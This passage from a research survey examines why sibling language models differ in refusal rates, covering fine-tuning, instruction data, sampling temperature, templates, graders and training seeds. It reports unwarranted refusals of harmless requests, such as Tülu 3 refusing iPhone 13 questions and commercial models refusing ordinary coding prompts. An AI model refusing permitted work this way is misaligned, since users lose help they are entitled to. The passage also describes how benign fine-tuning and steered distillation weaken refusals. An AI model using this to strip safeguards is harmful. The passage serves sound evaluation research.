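Fraser and colleagues interpret their result as a loss of safety, which assumes that the starting models had some. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they name and link to the pretrained base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, so either the description or the links must be wrong. NVIDIA's catalog lists Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct separately, and its page *mistralai / mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3* describes the Instruct model as a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3.

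If they used the linked models, the results need a different explanation. A base model often responds to a harmful request by rambling or continuing the text in an unrelated direction, which the grader counts as not fulfilling the request. Training on thousands of questions with answers makes the model better at following instructions, so it fulfills more requests of all kinds, including harmful ones. The base model had no trained refusal to lose. The control is consistent with this explanation, since a base model trained on its own output remains a base model and still fails to answer many requests.

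If they used the Instruct versions after all, a loss of safety is plausible for Llama. It is less plausible for Mistral, because Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes the Instruct model as a quick demonstration without any moderation mechanisms.

In both cases the control is valid evidence that the answers caused the difference, because the two groups of models share their starting weights, questions and training method. It is still unclear whether the answers removed refusals or taught the models to be useful. The distinction matters when comparing siblings. If one sibling is a base model trained on Alpaca and the other is the same base model trained on Alpaca and safety data, the first one's high compliance is the ordinary behavior of an assistant without safety training and should not be described as damage.

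Other experiments do show a loss of safety in models that definitely had safety training. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Xiangyu Qi and others in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three Instruct models on seven narrow tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the loss of safety much larger in all three models and on most tasks, and generally improved task accuracy too. A developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may therefore weaken refusals without noticing. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar loss when small assistants learn harmless tasks from another model's outputs, and finds that the prompt template used in training is an important factor.

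König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the self-generated-answer control on confirmed chat models in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They had Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned students from the same two families on those answers, also with LoRA and 4-bit weights. On 100 harmful requests, the Llama student gave unsafe answers to 2% and its teacher to 1%, while the Qwen student did so for 6% and its teacher for 4%. These differences amount to one or two requests. Together with the losses that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found, these results make it likely that refusals in real assistants also weaken because of the content or format of new data, and that fine-tuning itself does little harm.

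Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and the model became safer on average. The service checks every fine-tuned model against OpenAI's usage policies and may add other safeguards that customers can't see, so we can infer little from this result about the data's effect.

### Accidental patterns in instruction data

In the examples so far, refusals or helpful answers in the training data affected broadly similar behavior in the model. A model can also learn a rule that nobody intended. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose and quirks. If a chunk pairs unusual wording with an unusual kind of answer, the model may treat the wording as a signal for that kind of answer.

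Murray and colleagues built two tools to study this. The first searches for failures of a given type, such as refusing a harmless request. A language model writes prompts that combine random features ("the query is in Russian"), another model scores the target's answers, and features from the highest-scoring prompts appear more often in the next round. The second tool looks for the source of a failure by finding training answers that resemble the bad answer and counting the features their prompts share. This requires public training data, so they used it on Tülu 3.

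Tülu 3 refuses a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search of its training data found several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of that phone. Whoever wrote these examples presumably wanted the model to protect confidential information, but the model learned to refuse when a prompt mentions "iPhone 13". Apple released the phone in 2021, and the knowledge cutoff of Tülu 3's base model is December 2023, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the refusals. On a test of over-refusal, these refusals would look the same as those caused by overcautious safety training.

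The evidence in the iPhone case is a match between the data and the behavior. Murray and colleagues have stronger evidence for another case because they retrained models to test it. Tülu 3's SFT data includes CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that train the model to push back against users. Roughly 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer corrects the mistake. After this training, Tülu 3 also denies true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

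Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these corrections and different numbers of examples that accept a true claim. Removing corrections or adding true claims made false denials rarer, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot reduced false denials further. So the false denials came partly from the narrow format of the corrections and partly from a general tendency to contradict, which the rest of CoCoNot had strengthened. Ai2 counts CoCoNot among its safety and non-compliance data, so ablating the safety data would also change how Tülu 3 answers questions about inventors.

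Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. Murray and colleagues followed three of them through Tülu 3's DPO and reinforcement learning stages. The habits grew stronger in some cases and weaker in others, without a clear pattern, but generally did not disappear. Larger models learn them too. The 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Tülu 3, which share their SFT data, all showed the three habits tested across sizes.

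The search tool also found unwarranted refusals in commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 wrongly refused all 75 of the top prompts it produced for each of them, compared with 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. These percentages reflect how easily the tool found failures, not how often the models refuse in normal use. Without access to the training data, it is impossible to say whether safety examples or something else caused the refusals.

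Accidental patterns are a particular problem when comparing siblings, because a test may happen to use the wording of one model's training data. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction chunk from Tülu 3's mix, keeping the logic the same. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while the accuracy of Qwen2 7B, which had not trained on that mix, changed only slightly. The wording of a refusal benchmark could raise or lower one sibling's score in the same way.

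### What to hold fixed and what to search for

The safest comparison uses the same instruction data for both siblings, down to the individual answers. Matching only the prompts isn't enough, since Fraser and colleagues got very different models by changing only the answers. The learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the training template and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning should match too. Both siblings then have the same inherited refusals and accidental patterns.

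Researchers comparing published siblings can't control how the models were trained, but they can search both instruction datasets for refusals, including the parts labeled as chat, code or general knowledge. The simplest method is to look for stock refusal phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) applied a list of such phrases to a safety dataset and found that most of the matched responses open with a refusal and then give a reason. Phrase matching suits that kind of data, but it can miss responses in which the assistant politely changes the subject.

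Von Recum and colleagues offer a more thorough method. They start from a few known refusals and convert every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Then they pick the examples closest to the average of the known refusals, have a language model confirm them, add them to the known set and repeat. The results should be counted by topic. Even if refusals make up only 1% of a dataset, the model may learn to decline most questions about medication if nearly all of those refusals concern it. The prompts should be read too, since that is how one would notice the iPhone 13.

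No way of handling refusals in the instruction data is entirely neutral. Deleting those examples also removes the sensitive prompts, so the model gets less practice with such topics. Replacing each refusal with a helpful answer keeps the prompts but trains the model to comply. Keeping the refusals in both siblings' data is better for measuring what a safety step adds to a given dataset, while deleting them from both is better for comparing safety training with no safety training at all.

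Instruction data can affect refusals in ways that even a perfect search of the text would miss. König, Kazmi and colleagues suppressed the teachers' tendency to refuse by altering their internal activations, then collected answers to the same harmless prompts as before. Students trained on these answers became less safe, although the data contained no harmful requests. When the suppression was strong enough that the Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 83% of harmful requests, its student did so for 41%, compared with 6% for the control student. The corresponding Llama student reached 25%, compared with 2% for its control. The experiment had no control with a random alteration of the same size, so some of this effect may come from disturbing the teacher in general. The effect may also depend on teacher and student belonging to the same model family. When they do, one needs to know which model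 wrote the instruction data and whether anyone had modified that model, even if the data contain no refusals.

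## How far can decoding settings, prompts and graders produce the difference?

Even when both training histories are fully known, a gap between siblings may come from how they were tested. A measured refusal rate depends on the decoding settings, the text around each request and the grader that labels the answers. Developers usually publish recommended sampling settings and a prompt format with each model, so a tester who accepts the defaults may unknowingly test two siblings under different conditions.

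### How temperature changes a refusal rate

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature T widens the differences between token probabilities, and a high T narrows them. In the limit as T approaches 0, sampling always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

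Refusals are sensitive to temperature because the first few tokens largely determine whether an answer is a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a study of refusals at high temperatures, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen2.5 7B gave to one set of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I". Suppose an answer is a refusal if it starts with "Sorry" and compliant if it starts with "Sure", and that the probability of any other first token is negligible. If the score for "Sorry" is L higher than the score for "Sure", the probability of a refusal at temperature T is 1 / (1 + exp(−L/T)). The table shows this probability for an invented request where L is 2 for sibling A and 0.2 for sibling B.

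| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| B refuses | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0 | 38 | 33 |

The models are the same in every column. On a test of such requests, A and B would look identical under greedy decoding and 38 points apart at a temperature of 0.5. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a gap. If B's lead were −0.2, B would never refuse under greedy decoding, and the gap would be 100 points, compared with 43 at a temperature of 1.

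Top-p sampling can also change the refusal rate, because it limits the model to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At T = 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 88% for sibling A. If p is 0.8, "Sorry" is the only token left and A always refuses. If p is 0.9, "Sure" stays available and A refuses 88% of the time. These values are realistic, since Howard and colleagues list a default p of 0.8 for Qwen2.5, 0.9 for Llama 3.1 and 0.95 for Gemma 4.

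### How often the verdict changes between samples

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often sampling changes the verdict on a request. The experiment used four assistants with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 harmful requests from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. (Unlike a training seed, which affects the weights, a sampling seed affects only the choice of tokens.) Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

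Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. The next table shows the flip rate within a single temperature, or the percentage of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
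| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

Greedy decoding (T = 0) should give the same answer every time, but flips still occurred. Larsen attributes some of them to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Qwen 2.5's five greedy answers were identical for only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The grader caused other flips by giving different labels to identical answers, which happened for 9 of Qwen 2.5's requests.

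Larsen also found that the label of a single Llama answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Compared with the majority of five answers at a fixed temperature, agreement was 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at T = 1.0. One greedy answer is therefore a good measure of greedy behavior, but it may be a poor guide to behavior at the temperature people use. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, and the same category produced most of the apparent safety gains in Ma and colleagues' merges.

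Despite these flip rates, the overall refusal rate is much steadier than the label of any one request, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose 20% of the 876 requests are coin tosses between refusal and compliance and the rest never change. The standard deviation of the refusal rate is then √(175 × 0.25) / 876, or about 0.8 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the gap between two such models is about 1.1 points. With only 100 requests, the gap's standard deviation rises to about 3.2 points. Random sampling could therefore easily produce a 5-point gap on a small test with one answer per request, but not a 30-point gap.

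### Testing siblings at different temperatures

Sampling the two siblings at different temperatures would cause a systematic error that more samples can't remove. Howard and colleagues' data help estimate its size. They gave seven models 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts from three benchmarks and recorded which ones each model refused under greedy decoding. Then they sampled ten new answers to each refused prompt at higher temperatures and counted how many were still coherent refusals.

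At T = 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B kept 98.5% to 99.7% of its greedy refusals, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen2.5 7B kept 94.2% to 96.8%. At T = 2.0, the average across all models and benchmarks was 91.9%. Qwen3.8 27B lost the most, keeping 84.0% on one benchmark where Gemma 4 12B kept 94.9%. These percentages probably overstate the fall in the total refusal rate, because they cover only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding and omit those it starts refusing at a higher temperature.

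At ordinary settings, a mismatch in temperature probably accounts for a few percentage points at most. The error is larger if the test counts a prompt as a failure when any of several answers complies. At T = 1.0, between 3% (Llama) and 17% (Qwen2.5) of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. At T = 2.0, the range was 14.5% to 38%.

High temperatures can also make a model look safer than it is. In Larsen's experiment, the compliance rate was lowest at T = 1.0, where it was 3.0%, but Larsen warns that this may reflect incoherent answers rather than greater caution. Raising the temperature makes unsuitable tokens more likely, and after a few of them the text may stop making sense. A garbled answer to a harmful request doesn't help the requester, so a grader won't label it as compliance. Larsen didn't measure coherence, but Howard and colleagues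 did. With Llama's default top-p setting, their detector flagged 70.5% of its answers as degenerate at T = 1.5 and nearly all of them at T = 2.0, so they switched Llama to a stricter sampling method. A safety test at high temperature should count incoherent answers separately, because otherwise a sibling may get the better score by becoming incoherent at a lower temperature than the other.

### System prompts and chat templates

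A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, usually by whoever deploys the model. A chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking. Each developer chooses a template for post-training, so siblings from different developers often use different ones. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the tester supplies none, so running both siblings "without a system prompt" may give one an instruction that the other doesn't get.

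A system prompt may itself contain safety instructions. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta recommended a system prompt for Llama 2-Chat that tells the model to be helpful "while being safe", and used it for all the evaluations in the Llama 2 technical report. The published scores therefore measure the model and the prompt together.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested five models and found that adding a system prompt lowered the share of unsafe requests they fulfilled by 2% to 16%, even when the prompt asked only for helpfulness. Using the wrong chat template raised the share by 8% to 30% for Llama 2 and Gemma models but had little effect on Llama 3 models. Two siblings could therefore react very differently to the same formatting mistake.

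The wording of the system prompt can have an even larger effect. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested four wordings with five models on 36 protein-design prompts. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across the wordings. The rates of the other three models (Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro) varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because one wording explicitly stressed safety restrictions. These variations are larger than most gaps anyone would want to explain by training. Weidener and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's refusals are so steady because they come from the company's API and not from the weights. If so, comparing two models through an API may also measure safeguards that are not part of either model.

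### One common template or each model's own?

When siblings have different templates, testing them with a common one gives both models the same input, but the template may be unfamiliar to one or both. Giving each model its own template is closer to normal use, but it makes the template a confound. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used each model's own template to audit 21 open models, all with greedy decoding. That is sensible for describing how the models behave as released, but it can't show whether training or formatting caused a difference between two of them.

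Lyu and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the choice of prompt template can matter. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B Chat on the same grade-school math problems with different templates. One version used a plain chat template, and another used the same template plus Meta's safety prompt. They tested the models under both templates on 400 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating, averaged over three training seeds for the fine-tuned models.

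| Model | Tested with plain template | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned with plain template | 11.00 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuned with safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.08 |

When both models are tested with the plain template, the one trained with the safety prompt looks about 4 points safer than its sibling. It looks 17 points less safe when both are tested with the safety prompt, and 7 points less safe when each is tested with the template it was trained with. All three comparisons are accurate, but someone who ran only one could easily draw the wrong general conclusion.

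The likely reason is that fine-tuning ties the model's new tendency to answer to the format used in training. In an unfamiliar format, more of the original chat training remains in effect. Lyu and colleagues therefore advise developers to fine-tune without a safety prompt and add one when they deploy the model.

The best way to compare siblings is to test both models under both templates, as in the table. If the gap has the same direction and a similar size in both columns, the choice between these templates doesn't explain it. If the direction changes, which model is safer depends on the template, and any claim has to name the template. Averaging the two columns would hide the reversal. The same approach works for system prompts and temperatures, but the number of combinations grows quickly, so it makes sense to start with the settings where the siblings' defaults differ.

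A study that uses only one test template can't show how much the difference between two models depends on that template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* compares two versions of Gemma 2 2B trained with the same harmless data and the same larger model, one with chat markers in the training prompts and one without. When tested with the standard chat template, the first fulfilled 51.4% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and the second 19.2%, compared with 16.0% before this training. The second version is therefore safer in a chat, which is what most users care about, but the study doesn't show whether it would still be safer on prompts without chat markers, the format it was trained on.

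### How graders count refusals

A tester can detect refusals by matching stock phrases or by having a language model label each answer. Three papers compared both methods with human labels, and the model graders did better in each. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 answers from 32 models, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used 50 answers to harmful instructions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used 401 answers on which three human annotators agreed. The last test was easier because it left out answers the annotators disagreed on.

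| Source of human labels | Phrase matching agrees with humans | Model grader agrees with humans |
|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 68% | 86% |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% | 96.3% |

Phrase matching mostly errs by missing refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, it found only 53 of the 94 refusals, because many models decline in indirect language. It wrongly flagged 4 of the other 106 answers as refusals.

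The effect of such errors on a comparison depends on whether they are the same for both siblings. Let R be a model's true refusal rate, h the share of refusals that the grader catches, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as refusals. Then

measured rate = h R + f (1 − R)

If h and f are the same for both siblings, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (h − f), so grading errors shrink the gap but can't create one. For the phrase matcher above, h − f is about 0.53, so a true gap of 30 points would appear as 16. For the model grader in the same test, h − f is 0.80, so the same gap would appear as 24.

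If h differs between the siblings, their measured refusal rates can differ even when their true rates are the same. Suppose both refuse 80% of requests. Sibling A opens 95% of its refusals with a stock phrase, while B does so in only half of its refusals and otherwise steers the user toward something safer. Phrase matching would give refusal rates of 76% for A and 40% for B. Real models do differ in their refusal wording. Howard and colleagues had to add between 2 and 20 model-specific openings to a stock list to detect the refusals of their seven models.

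### When a grader favors one style

Style also affects model graders' verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer. In one test, the answers were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo judged the apologetic answer safer almost every time. Most of the other graders also tended to favor the apologetic answer, although Command R tended to favor the one without the apology and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

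In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers and compared them with a different model's answers. The first model's win rate rose by 10 to 15 points with five of the graders. Safety training often teaches a model to apologize, so graders could rate a sibling as safer than it is if it had learned to apologize but still gave the harmful content. Newer graders may be more robust than these, which date from 2024 or earlier. A tester can easily check a grader by adding an apology to a sample of answers and grading them again.

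A grader can also mark safe refusals as unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared a model grader with human labels on 500 answers. The grader marked 43 safe answers as unsafe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and then gave harmless related content, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed safe-completion training, which rewards helpfulness within safe limits and so may well encourage such answers. With such a grader, a model trained this way could look less safe than a sibling that gives one-line refusals.

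Partial help is hard to label even for people. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the agreement rate between two human annotators was 97% for refusals, 79% for compliance and 49% for partial refusals. Model graders therefore have no clear standard for such answers, and a sibling that often hedges will have a less certain score than one that either refuses or complies.

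Changing the grader can shift the overall refusal rate. Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 answers from two of the models. The graders agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but because most were refusals, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.62. The Llama grader labeled 87% of the answers as refusals, and the Claude grader 80%. Refusal rates from two papers with different graders could therefore differ by 7 points even if the answers were identical.

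How much the grader matters also depends on what it judges. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two graders gave similar rates of over-refusal but quite different rates of harmful compliance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that graders are more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

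Graders can disagree about individual answers without changing how models compare. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark covering eight kinds of harmful behavior, two graders labeled nearly 5 million answers with an agreement of κ = 0.80 and ranked eight models in the same order. Grader error is most worrying when the gap between siblings is small or when they refuse in different styles.

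Using the same grader for both siblings is necessary but doesn't solve the problem of style. A tester should also have people label a random sample of answers from each sibling, without showing them which model wrote which answer. This gives separate estimates of h and f for each model, and the true rate follows from

R = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

In the invented example, f is 0 for both siblings, and h is 0.95 for A and 0.5 for B. The corrected rates are 76% / 0.95 and 40% / 0.5, which both equal 80%, so the 36-point gap disappears.

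## How much do identically trained siblings differ by chance?

Two siblings trained from the same base model on the same data can refuse at different rates on the same test because their training runs used different seeds. If retraining without any deliberate change can move a refusal rate by 5 points, a 5-point gap between two siblings is weak evidence that safety training caused the difference.

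The best evidence on this variation comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, in which Chang, Kuo and colleagues trained 150 assistants that differed only in their pretraining data and random seeds.

### The 150 models

Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, an open collection from Ai2 that covers 25 pretraining recipes (text corpora with different sources and filtering). For each recipe they used three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They made two post-trained copies of each of these 75 models by fine-tuning on Tülu 3's SFT data, including its safety examples, and then applying DPO. The two copies differ only in the order of their post-training examples.

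Every model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 1. Each prompt contains a harmful request worded to get around a model's refusals. WildGuard, a grading model, labeled each answer a refusal or a non-refusal, and Chang and colleagues left out incoherent answers. Here, a model "fails" on a prompt when it doesn't refuse.

Identically trained siblings start as copies of one base model, so models from separate pretraining runs aren't siblings, even when the runs use the same recipe and differ only in their seeds. Comparing these two kinds of pair shows how much sharing a base model matters.

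### Which prompts a model fails on

For each model and prompt, Chang and colleagues calculated the failure rate, which is the share of answers that were not refusals. A model that failed in 7 of 20 answers gets 0.35 for that prompt. Each model has 3,212 such rates, and the correlation r between two models' rates measures how much they tend to fail on the same prompts.

This raw correlation is too low, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. Even a model compared with itself on fresh answers would score below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into odd- and even-numbered ones and calculated the correlation h between the two halves. Each half has only 10 answers per prompt, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability ρ of the full 20:

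ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

Then they divided the raw correlation between models A and B by the highest value that noise would allow:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρA ρB)

If h is 0.90 for both models, their reliability is 1.80 / 1.90, or about 0.947, and a raw correlation of 0.933 becomes 0.985. A typical pair of copies in the study has similar numbers.

The table gives the average corrected correlations. The last column covers 1,212 prompts that combine a limited set of requests with a limited set of disguises. For these, Chang and colleagues estimated how hard each request and each disguise generally was for a given model, and subtracted both estimates.

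| What the two models share | All prompts | 95% interval | After removing general difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 | 0.946 |
| Pretraining recipe only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 | 0.365 |

Two copies of one base model fail on almost exactly the same prompts. A different pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and a different recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. The order of the three values was the same in all 25 recipes. The correlation of 0.811 partly reflects what nearly all models have in common. Some disguises work on nearly every model and some requests are easy for nearly every model to refuse, so any two models will largely agree. With that common part removed (last column), models from different runs agree much less, while copies still agree closely.

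Reusing a seed doesn't reproduce a base model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, data and code. Tiny differences in GPU computation made such runs diverge from the first training step. Models post-trained from the original and the reruns correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for copies. Two developers who want comparable siblings therefore have to start from the same saved weights.

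Copies of a base model write similar answers, so WildGuard might repeat the same mistakes on both, and these correlations would then make the copies look more alike than they are. To check this, two authors labeled 1,200 answers from four models. By their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for copies than for models from different runs (interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 higher by WildGuard's labels on the same answers. The difference between copies and models from different runs is very likely real, but four models are too few to establish its size.

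### How often a model fails

Two models' failure rates can be highly correlated across prompts even if one model fails more often. If B fails 10 percentage points more often than A on every prompt, the correlation is exactly 1, yet a safety benchmark would show a 10-point gap. Chang and colleagues therefore analyzed each model's average failure rate separately and split its variance into three parts.

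| Source of variation | Standard deviation in percentage points | Share of variance | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining recipe | 3.5 | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 2.7 | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The pretraining recipe had little influence on which prompts a model fails on, but it may have the largest influence on how often the model fails. The intervals are too wide to be sure how the influences rank, and the ranking changes with the test. With Qwen3Guard as the grader, the recipe's share falls to 23% and the pretraining run's share rises to 49%. On harmless prompts, the pretraining run's share is 72%.

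Siblings share both the recipe and the pretraining run, so only the variation in the last row applies to them. The difference between two siblings with identical training has a standard deviation of 2.1 × √2, or about 3.0 points. The same calculation gives 4.8 points for two models from different runs of one recipe and 6.9 points for models from different recipes. A shared base model removes most of the chance variation in failure rates, but two identically trained siblings can still easily differ by 3 points, and occasionally by 6.

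These standard deviations depend on WildGuard, which often misclassified refusals as non-refusals. Correcting its errors with human labels lowers the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. If the errors affect all models in the same proportion, the true standard deviations are about half as large. The shares in the table already include this correction.

Refusal rates on some benchmarks vary more between seeds than the average over many prompts does. In a separate check on OLMo 2 1B, Chang and colleagues changed only the seed of the DPO stage. The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates among three seeds ranged from 2.8 to 7.6 points across seven prompt sources, with the largest gap on a test of over-refusal. A repeat run with the same seeds stayed within 1.6 points of the original on every source, so most of these differences came from the order of the DPO data.

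### A second set of safety data

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same 110,800 safety examples. To test whether the result depended on those examples, Chang and colleagues replaced all of them with an equal number from other public datasets. They kept the number of refusals to harmful prompts and the rest of the training the same. They retrained the three base models of one recipe with two seeds each.

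With the new safety data, copies of one base model correlated at 0.966 and models from different runs at 0.788. The difference of 0.178 is almost the same as the 0.175 found with the original data for the same base models and seeds. The higher correlation between models that share a base is therefore not specific to Tülu 3's safety examples.

Chang and colleagues predicted that models with the same base but different safety data would correlate above 0.811, but the correlation was only 0.558. Changing the safety data altered which prompts a model fails on more than a new pretraining run did, so the researchers limit their main finding to models with the same post-training. Nearly all of the drop came from one source of test prompts, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the other. This is probably because the original safety data included training prompts from the first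 source.

The average failure rate fell from 49% with the original safety data to 25% with the replacement. This 24-point drop is eight times the standard deviation of chance differences between two identically trained copies, so the safety data must account for nearly all of it.

If two sibling models share a base and fail on clearly different prompts, the post-training seed probably isn't the cause, because copies that differ only in that seed correlate at about 0.98. Some other difference in their post-training is more likely, although the correlation can't separate the effects of safety data from those of instruction data. Comparing overall rates is less informative, because a seed alone can produce a gap of several points.

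### Do larger models vary as much?

Chang and colleagues' largest models have 1 billion parameters, while many assistants have at least ten times as many. With the same recipe, the advantage of copies over different runs was similar at 150 million (0.204), 300 million (0.211) and 1 billion parameters (0.171), but this range is too small to predict the behavior of a 70-billion-parameter model. The experiment requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and one such run at 7 billion parameters can take about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. All their models also come from one family and use one post-training method.

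Variation in overall rates is easier to study in larger models, because researchers can repeat the fine-tuning without repeating the pretraining. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using LoRA and three seeds for each combination. They measured compliance with 288 harmful requests under greedy decoding, so random sampling of answers can't explain differences between seeds.

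The highest and lowest results among the three seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The average range of three draws from a normal distribution is 1.69 standard deviations, so a range of 5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3. In 4 of the 40 combinations, fine-tuning raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points with some seeds and by less with others, so someone who trained only one model could have reached either conclusion about whether the dataset weakens refusals. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the spread between seeds may be larger or smaller with longer training.

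Other experiments found less variation. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points in the success rate of harmful requests, using three seeds each on Mistral 7B and a Llama model. The main differences between its training methods were larger. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety recipes on Qwen3 8B. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points in over-refusal on the benchmark XSTest. Together with the OLMo 2 result, this suggests that confirming a gap in over-refusal takes more training runs than confirming an equal gap in harmful compliance.

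A standard deviation of 2 or 3 points is therefore a reasonable first guess for larger models, but some combinations of model and data vary far more, and a single run can't show which ones.

### How many training runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a developer trains n models with a safety step and n without, each with a different seed, and compares the two averages. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured rate between seeds. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, and the variances of two independent averages add up, so the standard error of the difference is

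SE = √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ √(2/n)

In the widest case in Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, five Llama models trained on the same data fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. We can use this 9-point range to estimate σ cautiously. Five draws from a normal distribution have an average range of 2.33 standard deviations, so σ is about 9 / 2.33 = 3.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then 3.9 × √2, or about 5.5 points, with one run per version, and 3.9 × √0.4, or about 2.5 points, with five.

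The table also includes other numbers of runs and the value of 2.1 points from Chang and colleagues. The margin is 1.96 standard errors, so if the safety step had no effect, the difference would fall within it 95% of the time.

| Runs per version | Standard error, σ = 3.9 | Margin, σ = 3.9 | Standard error, σ = 2.1 | Margin, σ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 10.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
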